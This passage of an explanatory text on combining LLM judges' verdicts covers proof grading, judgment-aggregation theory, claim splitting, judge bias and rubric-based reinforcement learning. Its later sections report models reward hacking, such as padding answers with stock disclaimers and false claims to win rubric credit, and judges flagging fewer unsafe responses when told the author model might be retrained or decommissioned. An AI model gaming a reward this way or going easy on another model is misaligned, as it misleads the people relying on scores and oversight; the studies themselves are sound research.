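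Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that scorers trained on estimates of how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer chose solutions best when only the last step's score was used. The last score takes the whole solution into account, while multiplying the scores counts the same chance of success repeatedly. For scorers trained on verdicts from people or an LLM judge, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one worked better.

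### Step scorers that judge the answer

The same team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained scorers on three kinds of labels and gave them two tests. In the first, each scorer chose one of eight solutions, and a program checked the answer. The second used ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first faulty step, if any. A scorer does well on its 100-point scale only if it both finds the errors and accepts sound solutions.

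| Source of the training labels | Training solutions | Right answers chosen | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order of the three scorers reverses. The differences between them in the first test are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. The test is also biased because it counts a solution with a right answer and faulty steps as a success, so correctly rejecting such a solution can only lower a scorer's result.

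Developers who use this test to improve a step scorer therefore push it towards judging answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in scorers that other teams had released. In four of them, the last step, which usually states the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score is the minimum and largely determines the product, so the grade often depended mainly on the answer.

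They also collected the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but faulty steps. Averaged over four sets of problems, the team's own two scorers located the error 53.9% and 58.1% of the time, while no other scorer did so more than 38.2% of the time. The team had trained its scorers only on solutions where the automatic completions and an LLM judge agreed on the location of the first error. In an earlier trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data.

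This improvement didn't carry over to harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave the larger Qwen scorer the same task on solutions to recent olympiad problems, and its score fell from 78.3 to 37.3. By then, many researchers had switched from scorers that return only numbers to LLM judges that write out their criticism, partly because, according to Pandit and colleagues, the older scorers had brought little improvement over outcome scores in training.

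### Step-by-step grading of proofs

A proof often has no final answer that a program could check, so its grade depends on the reasoning. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to open-ended problems. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A step fails if it is wrong, lacks justification or builds on an earlier mistake, and a solution passes only if every step does. The experts accepted more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps but only 4 of its 72 solutions, so averaging over steps would have made its solutions look much better than they were.

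Each LLM judge then gave a verdict on every step, and the researchers used the same rule to derive its verdict on the whole solution. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% |

The judges did better on whole solutions partly because a judge that objects to the wrong step of a flawed proof still correctly rejects the proof. The weakest judges accepted nearly every step, and no method of combining step verdicts can recover an error that all of them missed.

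Asking for a verdict on every step also helped the strongest judges find the first error. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 70.6% when it was asked directly for the first faulty step, and 76.7% when the researchers identified that step from its verdicts on all the steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5% to 66.1%. Results for weaker judges were mixed.

None of this compares step-by-step grading with a single verdict on the whole proof. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 429 proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. A proof counted as sound if it had earned at least 6 points. In the step-by-step version, the model split the proof into steps, judged each one in a separate request and passed the proof only if every step passed.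 The published rates imply that about 94 proofs were sound and give roughly these counts.

| Method | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 74 of 94 | 26 of 335 | 89.1% |
| Every step must pass | 34 of 94 | 4 of 335 | 85.1% |

Step-by-step grading let through far fewer flawed proofs but rejected most of the sound ones. As with claims, a small error rate per step is enough to cause these rejections. A judge that wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, independently, passes only 35% of sound ten-step proofs. The two methods also applied different standards. A proof with 6 points may contain a minor slip, which the experts forgave, but step-by-step grading required every step to pass.

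The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the splitting. The whole-proof prompt in the table allowed small, easily fixed mistakes. With another whole-proof prompt, which required rigorous justification for every step, the same model passed about 25 of the sound proofs and only one flawed one, again by majority vote over five readings. This prompt made the model stricter than the version with separate requests did. It also required the judge to go through the proof step by step before giving a verdict, so the grading was holistic only in that no program combined the verdicts.

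### Marking schemes and overall grades

Human examiners often work between these extremes, with a marking scheme that gives points for reaching certain stages of a proof. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had a language model write such a scheme for each of 145 competition problems. In one scheme, the first stage earns 1 point and three others earn 2 each. The last stage is a lemma, and a partial proof of it can earn 1 point, so an otherwise perfect solution would add up to 6 out of 7. But the scheme caps the total at 5 if the lemma is flawed, which keeps good work elsewhere from making up for a broken argument.

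Experts used these schemes to grade 435 proofs written by language models. The next table shows how much the grades given by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, differed from the experts' grades.

| What o3 received with the proof | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| A reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| The marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
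| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, o3 graded too generously, especially on poor proofs. The marking scheme reduced this error more than the reference solution did. However, the experts had used the same scheme, and o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave it a different one for the same problem, so part of the benefit came from sharing the experts' standard.

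Splitting grading into two passes helped only weaker judges. When o3 listed the errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict in one pass, then assigned points in a second, its average grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.07. For the smaller o4-mini, it fell from 1.37 to 1.25. Fact-checkers show a similar tendency, with several exceptions.

A rigid marking scheme can also penalize a valid proof that takes another route. One grading prompt printed in *QED-Nano* (2026) settles such conflicts by ranking the validity of the reasoning first, the constraints of the problem second, and the marking scheme third. The scheme is only advisory, so a proof can use different techniques or reach the stages in a different order.

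A judge can do well without a marking scheme. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested several models on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-style proofs with expert grades. Each model was given a proof and a reference solution and asked for one overall score. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts 85.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0% and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B 87.5%. These differences could be due to chance. Failing every proof would have matched the experts 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were flawed.

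Three cheap models then graded all 1,000 proofs. A majority vote passed 91% of the sound proofs, and 74% of its passes were correct. When all three models had to agree, they passed 78% of the sound proofs, and 86% of their passes were correct. Requiring several overall verdicts to agree thus reduced false passes with a much smaller loss of sound proofs than Mahdavi and colleagues saw when they required every step to pass. The two studies used different proofs and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

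### How much does agreement with experts show?

Agreement with experts can overstate how well a judge follows an argument. On another set of graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a crude rule that failed every proof if the problem contained the word "triangle" and passed any other proof that contained a row of three hyphens. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens.

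The team also trained a small judge to match human verdicts on proofs. It got better at grading proofs, but no better at identifying which solutions to a set of hard numerical problems had correct answers. The team suspects that it had mainly learned to detect missing justifications and other matters of style.

Averages can hide individual mistakes as well. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that humans check individual grades. For example, GPT-5, acting as a grader, passed 7 of 48 proofs of two very hard problems, though all 48 contained critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five readings eliminated these false passes. When sound proofs are this rare, most passes are false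 even if the judge has a low error rate.

Experts make mistakes too. On the set with the triangles, Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that humans are 90.4% accurate. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but their agreement varied considerably across the eight things they graded.

### When a computer checks every step

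Checking steps gives a complete guarantee only when the proof is in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and a program rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Grayzel gives the example of AlphaProof, a system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs. Here "all steps must pass" is the right aggregation rule, because the conclusion follows if every step is valid. Each check is certain, so doubt doesn't build up in a long proof as it does over 20 claims at 95% confidence.

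Steps in ordinary language lack this guarantee, even if a judge finds no fault in them. They leave things for the reader to fill in, and an error can lie in what is left out. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and dealt with only one. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step, but the human experts noticed the missing case. Lean would not have accepted the proof until every case was proved. In another solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim and proved it for a single input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that too. Words can also change meaning between steps, whereas a formal definition stays fixed.

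A formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. Ma and colleagues quote an olympiad problem that asks for all positive integers *a* and *b* such that the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* is the same for every sufficiently large *n*. The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a translator who used them and forgot the word "positive" would have stated a different problem. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, for example, the two numbers are 5 and 5*ⁿ*, whose greatest common divisor is always 5. Lean could then accept a proof that there are infinitely many solutions. Every step of that proof would be valid, so someone would have to compare the formal statement with the original problem to catch the mistake.

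## Can graders, or whoever writes the list of premises, steer the verdict?

A judge can sometimes get the result they want by voting against a premise they accept. In the contract case, judge Z thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't break it, so Z wants the defendant to win. If the court votes issue by issue and everyone votes honestly, the defendant loses. Z can prevent this by voting that the contract was invalid.

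| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | No (honest view: yes) | No | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | No |

Judge Y could get the same result by voting that there was no breach. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither judge has a reason to misreport, because both already vote for the defendant and the only other vote would help the plaintiff.

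### Which voting rules can a liar exploit?

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's verdict on some proposition could ever change that verdict by submitting false judgments. A rule can be manipulable in this sense even if no member would want to manipulate it.

They proved that if a rule accepts every combination of rational opinions, it is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity, two of the conditions in the canonical impossibility theorem. Under independence, a member's votes on other propositions can't affect the verdict on this one, so only a false vote on the proposition itself could matter. Monotonicity ensures that voting against one's own view never helps that view. The premise-based procedure violates independence for the conclusion, which is why Z's vote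 on the contract could change the verdict on liability. On the premises themselves it satisfies both conditions, so no judge can lie to make the court adopt their own view of whether the contract was valid.

The same two conditions lead to another impossibility theorem. Suppose an agenda is path-connected, as P, Q, R and their connection rule are. Then dictatorship is the only non-manipulable rule that always gives complete and consistent verdicts and can accept or reject any proposition, depending on the members' opinions.

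One way to prevent manipulation is to give up complete verdicts, as the conclusion-based procedure and large-majority thresholds do. The veto rule is also non-manipulable if the connection rule is fixed in advance, because it satisfies independence and monotonicity. But a judge under the veto rule doesn't need to lie to reject an answer, since one honest "no" is enough.

### Graders who care about outcomes or reasons

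Whether members use an opportunity to manipulate depends on what they want. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but wants the group to deny it because accepting it would raise the company's taxes. A rule is strategy-proof, for a given kind of motive, if no member with that motive can get a result they prefer by misreporting their judgments. When members want the group's judgments to be as close as possible to their own, strategy-proof and non-manipulable rules are the same.

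An outcome-oriented member cares only that the group reaches the conclusion they think correct, while a reason-oriented member cares only about the premises. The conclusion-based procedure is strategy-proof for both, but the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof only for reason-oriented members. If judge Z were reason-oriented, perhaps because the finding would set a precedent, Z would not vote that the contract was invalid, since that would lead the court to a finding Z considers mistaken.

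Dietrich and List found that the two procedures give the same conclusion in equilibrium when members are outcome-oriented. Under the premise-based procedure, a member who rejects the conclusion can never do worse by voting against every premise, and a member who accepts it votes for every premise. Each premise then gets as many votes as the conclusion would have got. In the contract case, Y and Z vote "no" on both issues, X votes "yes" on both, and the defendant wins.

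Such voting would cancel the premise-based procedure's advantage on safe answers. In the earlier three-judge example, the share of safe answers that the premise-based panel passes would fall from 61.5% to 48.5%, the same as the conclusion-based panel's. It would also make the findings on the premises less reliable. If judges A, B and C graded the ibuprofen advice this way, B and C would vote against both premises, and the panel would report that the dose was wrong even though two of the three judges know it is right.

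The strategic voters that de Clippel and Eliaz studied did better because they all wanted the group to be right, whereas Dietrich and List's outcome-oriented members each wanted the group to agree with them.

### Choosing the procedure after seeing the votes

Someone who already knows how the judges have voted can also steer the verdict by choosing the procedure. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, tested whether people have a stable preference for one procedure over the other. In the first experiment, 260 people read how seven experts had rated an employee. Four experts thought the employee was competent and four thought the employee was motivated, but only two thought both. After reading an argument for each procedure, 61% of participants decided that the employee was "competent and motivated", which is the premise-based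 result.

The same people later saw the same pattern of votes with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words. Now only 45% accepted the premise-based result, that the employee was both. Each time, a majority chose the verdict that was kinder to the employee. A second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and", which made the conclusion-based verdict the kinder one when the words were positive. People chose the conclusion-based verdict in 57% of the decisions with positive words and 44% of those with negative words.

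All the participants saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the shifts. They were also choosing a procedure for other people's votes, not voting strategically themselves. Still, the shifts are large for a change of wording. A developer who chooses an aggregation rule after seeing which models it favours could be influenced in the same way, even without meaning to cheat.

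### Changing the questions

Whoever writes the list of questions can reverse a verdict without voting. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. The chair knows that most members disagree, so he replaces that question with two others.

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
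|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would growth mean rising prices? (added) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board accepts both new propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. A rubric writer does the same by replacing "Is the answer safe to follow?" with one criterion for the dose and another for drug interactions. A majority of judges A, B and C would have failed the ibuprofen advice on the original question, but the panel passes it on both criteria.

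Independence gives partial protection against steering. As long as "prices will rise" stays on the list, a majority vote on it gives the same result whatever else the chair adds or removes. Majority voting satisfies independence, but the chair still succeeded under it because the board no longer voted on prices directly, and its view on them followed from its answers to other questions.

Dietrich therefore looked for rules that also protect implicit opinions, at least unanimous ones. If something follows from every member's judgments, it should follow from the group's judgments too. Dietrich showed that a rule satisfies this condition only if the group always adopts the full set of judgments of some member, though not necessarily the same member each time. The veto rule violates this condition because judges A, B and C all believe that at least one of P and Q is true, but the panel rejects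 both.

On almost every agenda with more than two propositions, only dictatorship satisfies both this condition and independence. That includes P, Q and R, even when the connection rule is fixed rather than voted on. The exceptions are agendas whose propositions form a chain, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and "by at most 3%".

### The same opinions under different premises

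A writer can even keep the questions on the same subject and change only which facts count as premises. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) adapt an example from 1991, when German politicians debated whether to move the parliament and the government from Bonn to Berlin. The politicians also considered a motion that the two should be in the same city. Suppose a hypothetical committee of three has to decide whether to move both.

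| | Move parliament? | Move government? | Same city? | Move both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the premises are "move parliament" and "move government", both pass and the committee moves both institutions. If the premises are "move parliament" and "same city", the second fails and the committee doesn't move both. Either pair is enough to settle the whole question, and the members' views are the same in both cases.

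Lists of claims allow the same choice. Suppose a chatbot writes that work on a tunnel began in 1950 and ended in 1958. A model splitting this into claims could pair "work began in 1950" with either "work ended in 1958" or "work took eight years". Judge A agrees with both dates, judge B thinks work ended in 1959, and judge C thinks it began in 1949. With the first pair, each claim passes by two votes to one, so the panel accepts the answer. With the second, only judge A accepts that the work took eight years, so the panel rejects the answer.

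Cariani and colleagues call a rule translation invariant if redrawing the premises in this way never changes the verdict. They proved that, with enough premises, a rule that always gives complete verdicts is translation invariant only if it adopts one member's full set of opinions. The choice of member can depend only on which members agree with each other on everything. For a panel of three, three basic premises are enough. Such a rule can't treat the members equally, because it still has to choose one when no two members fully agree. It is also open to strategic voting unless it always chooses the same member. A group therefore has to accept a dictator, strategic voting or verdicts that depend on how the premises are drawn.

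They think the weak point is the requirement that a panel answer every question. A panel that may leave questions open can adopt the most common full set of opinions and report any tie. The contract case would be a three-way tie, which accurately describes the court's opinions but doesn't tell the parties who has won.

### How the splitter changes the score

In premise-wise grading of factual answers, a splitting model usually writes the list of premises. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of splitter affects FActScore. It used biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models from 2023 or earlier, and kept the texts and the claim checker the same. The table shows five of the seven splitters, and its last two columns give the scores of two of the 12 models.

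| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average FActScore | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' 2023 prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| PredPatt, based on grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |

PredPatt, which builds claims from the grammatical structure of each sentence, lowered the average by about ten points and moved GPT-4 from first place to third. Many of its claims were faulty. For instance, it turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." The original sentences supported only 86% of its claims, compared with 96% or more for the other splitters in the table. Removing the unsupported claims raised GPT-4's score to 43.8%,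 but ChatGPT was still ahead at 45.1%.

GPT-4 ranked first with all six of the other splitters, and their averages differed by only 2.3 points, even though one splitter produced more than twice as many claims as another. So someone could not count on changing a model ranking by swapping one reasonable splitter for another.

The verdict on a single answer is easier to affect. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's prompt often produces claims that repeat earlier ones and add a detail. Suppose a biography contains nine true claims and the sentence "She studied law in Paris in 1985", in which only the city is wrong. The splitter could divide that sentence into claims in several ways.

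| Claims from the sentence | True claims in the biography | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She studied law in Paris in 1985. | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| She studied in Paris. She studied law in Paris. She studied law in Paris in 1985. | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| She studied law. She studied law in 1985. She studied law in Paris in 1985. | 11 of 12 | 92% |

The biography has one mistake in every row. In the second row the mistake comes first, so every later claim repeats it. A rule that every claim must be true would reject the biography in all three cases, so it is harder to influence by splitting, at least if the checker makes no errors. Taking the majority label is riskier, because it would mark the biography false with the second row's split and true with the third's. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses the majority rule in one of its fact-checking tests.

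Removing redundant claims before scoring can make the verdict harder to steer. Wanner and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this, CORE, which selects claims that are unique and informative. But researchers disagree about what an atomic claim is, which leaves room for steering. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, call the definition a "contentious issue" and propose their own, which requires a claim to be indivisible, unambiguous, verifiable and independent of context.

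Their benchmark also illustrates how much the author of a list can leave out. Annotators sorted the 2,907 sentences of 500 Chinese answers into facts, opinions, instructions and others, and extracted claims only from the facts. Excluding instructions is reasonable for their example, "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore", but it would also exclude "Take ibuprofen for the pain". That advice is dangerous for a patient on warfarin, and a score based on this scheme would ignore it.

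### The power of the rubric's author

A rubric's author has the same kinds of influence. Listing three versions of one requirement triples its weight in a sum, and leaving a requirement out sets its weight to zero. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that judges may ignore anything a rubric doesn't name, and they describe research in which judges' verdicts changed with the rubric's wording. Simple sums also cause a problem when one criterion depends on another. For example, an answer might earn a point for clearly explaining a wrong dose.

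In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a strong model turned existing exams into rubrics, which various LLM judges used to grade the same answers. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the judges didn't favour models from their own families. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained. On exams like these, whoever supplies the official answer therefore has far more influence over the grades than whoever picks the judge.

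The choice of judge affects the verdict more in borderline cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of models and instructions for classifying answers. All 60 were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but more detailed prompts made the judges stricter. Pairs of designs that differed only in the model disagreed on an average of 36.5% of ambiguous items. On one group of close cases, the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer could therefore choose a strict or a lenient judge and defend either choice by citing its overall accuracy.

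### Bias that works like a strategic vote

An LLM judge can affect a panel as judge Z did even without a motive. Suppose judge B rejects the ibuprofen advice because of the bleeding risk, and this bad impression makes it mark the correct dose as wrong. B's votes are now "no" and "no", P fails by two to one, and the panel rejects the advice. A strategic B would have cast the same votes. Here the error protects the patient, but a good impression could just as easily turn a justified "no" into a "yes". *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found signs of such halo effects in all 12 LLM essay judges it tested.

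A judge may also be biased towards its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this with 12 models from 2025 that graded each other's outputs and their own, criterion by criterion. The study took the criteria that an output really failed, measured how often a judge wrongly passed them, and calculated

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{rate of wrong passes on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average rate of wrong passes on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

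Dividing by the second rate separates self-preference from general leniency. A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient with its own outputs, and a ratio below 1 means it is harsher on them. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, so the right verdict was certain. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the study used the majority verdict of five judges as its standard.

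| Judge | Programming tests | Medical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares rare errors, since 97% of its verdicts on the programming tests were correct. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when grading, so the cause may not be favouritism. Either way, the effect on the score is the same, and clear criteria didn't prevent it. On the medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and stronger on criteria that describe faults than on those that describe merits.

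These results seem to conflict with the exam study, which found no family bias. An exam rubric gives the judge the official answer to compare with, whereas a programming test requires the judge to work out what the code would do, so its own misunderstandings can affect the verdict more.

Splitting the grade into criteria gives no special protection against self-preference. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the bias was about as strong as when judges scored whole answers, though weaker than when they chose between two answers. Judging one criterion at a time made the bias slightly stronger than judging all the criteria together. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

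Judges can also respond to consequences that shouldn't affect the verdict, as an outcome-oriented voter does. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three LLM judges decided whether responses were unsafe. Their prompts described different consequences for the model that wrote the responses, such as retraining or decommissioning. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges flagged no more responses than they did without this information, and often fewer. That count includes cases with no change, so it overstates how often the judges became more lenient. They also gave only overall verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be more lenient on individual criteria.

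Independence protects the verdict against changes to the list on the assumption that a judge's opinion of P stays the same whatever else is on the agenda. LLM judges can violate that assumption. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the same prompt, even when the response is identical. A rubric's author could then change the verdict on "the dose is right" by adding criteria about tone and layout, even if the panel takes a separate majority vote on each criterion. Sending each criterion in its own request prevents this, but it costs more and slightly increases self-preference.

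## Can a model in training exploit one kind of grading?

A model in training can exploit either kind of grading. Training raises the grader's score whether or not the answers improve. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the answers move away from what the score was meant to measure. Under premise-wise grading, a model can learn to meet the easy criteria or add many true but trivial claims. Under holistic grading, it can learn to write at the length and in the style that the judge happens to score highly.

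### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers use rubrics to grade answers that no program can check, such as medical advice. Gunjal and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones in each group more likely. Rubrics are also used in maths, where a program can often check the final answer. Chen and colleagues describe work that uses them to penalize faulty steps that such a check would miss.

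Gunjal and colleagues tested a score given without any rubric, alongside the weighted sum and the single score for the whole checklist. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the best rubric-trained model did up to 31% better in relative terms than one trained on the score without a rubric. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on the score without a rubric got 23.9% on HealthBench. The result rose to 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer, and to 35.9% when the judge had a rubric based on the reference.

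HealthBench itself grades by rubric, so a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics will do well on it even if readers don't find its answers better. The team's other test, a set of multiple-choice science questions, doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was at most 7%.

### Why a weighted sum pays for the cheapest criteria

Let $p_j$ be the chance that the model's answer meets criterion $j$, and $w_j$ the weight of that criterion. The expected reward under a weighted sum is

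$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Raising any $p_j$ by one percentage point increases the expected reward by an amount that depends only on the criterion's weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. The rubric for the patient on warfarin has weights of 1.0 for the right dose, 1.0 for taking account of the warfarin, 0.7 for saying when to see a doctor and 0.3 for plain language. Suppose the chatbot takes account of the warfarin in 30% of its answers and says when to see a doctor in 40%. If it learns to end every answer with a stock line about seeing a doctor, its expected reward rises by 0.6 × 0.7 / 3.0 = 0.14. If it learns enough about drug interactions to take account of the warfarin in 40% of answers, its expected reward rises by only 0.1 × 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.03. The stock line requires no medical knowledge, so the chatbot is likely to learn it first.

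*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument and tests it before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

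### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A rubric score can rise without the answers getting better, for two reasons. The judge may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect the training. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three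 panel members rejected.

| Run | Training judge's agreement with the panel's majority | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

Late in training, the medical model with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, mostly learned how to get credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

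Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In a third of the 53,447 cases, the criterion required two things and the judge passed it when the answer met only one. For example, a judge might pass "warns against ibuprofen and explains the bleeding risk" when the answer contains only the warning. In other cases, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim.

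The panel's verdicts were more a second opinion than a source of truth. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76.

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the team compared the medical model trained with the better judge to the starting model, the same model before rubric training, on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

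| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should have, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, such as false or invented statements. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer but would struggle to list every way it could mislead.

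During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Answers that met more of the "contain" criteria tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. An average such as FActScore could therefore miss the increase in false claims.

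These results may overstate the reversal. The prompt for judging without a rubric included instructions to look for padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so the judges were looking for the faults that the training produced. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and where both kinds of judging had a majority winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of questions, compared with 82% in the main test. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The team ran each configuration only once and did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help.

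### Is the weighted sum to blame?

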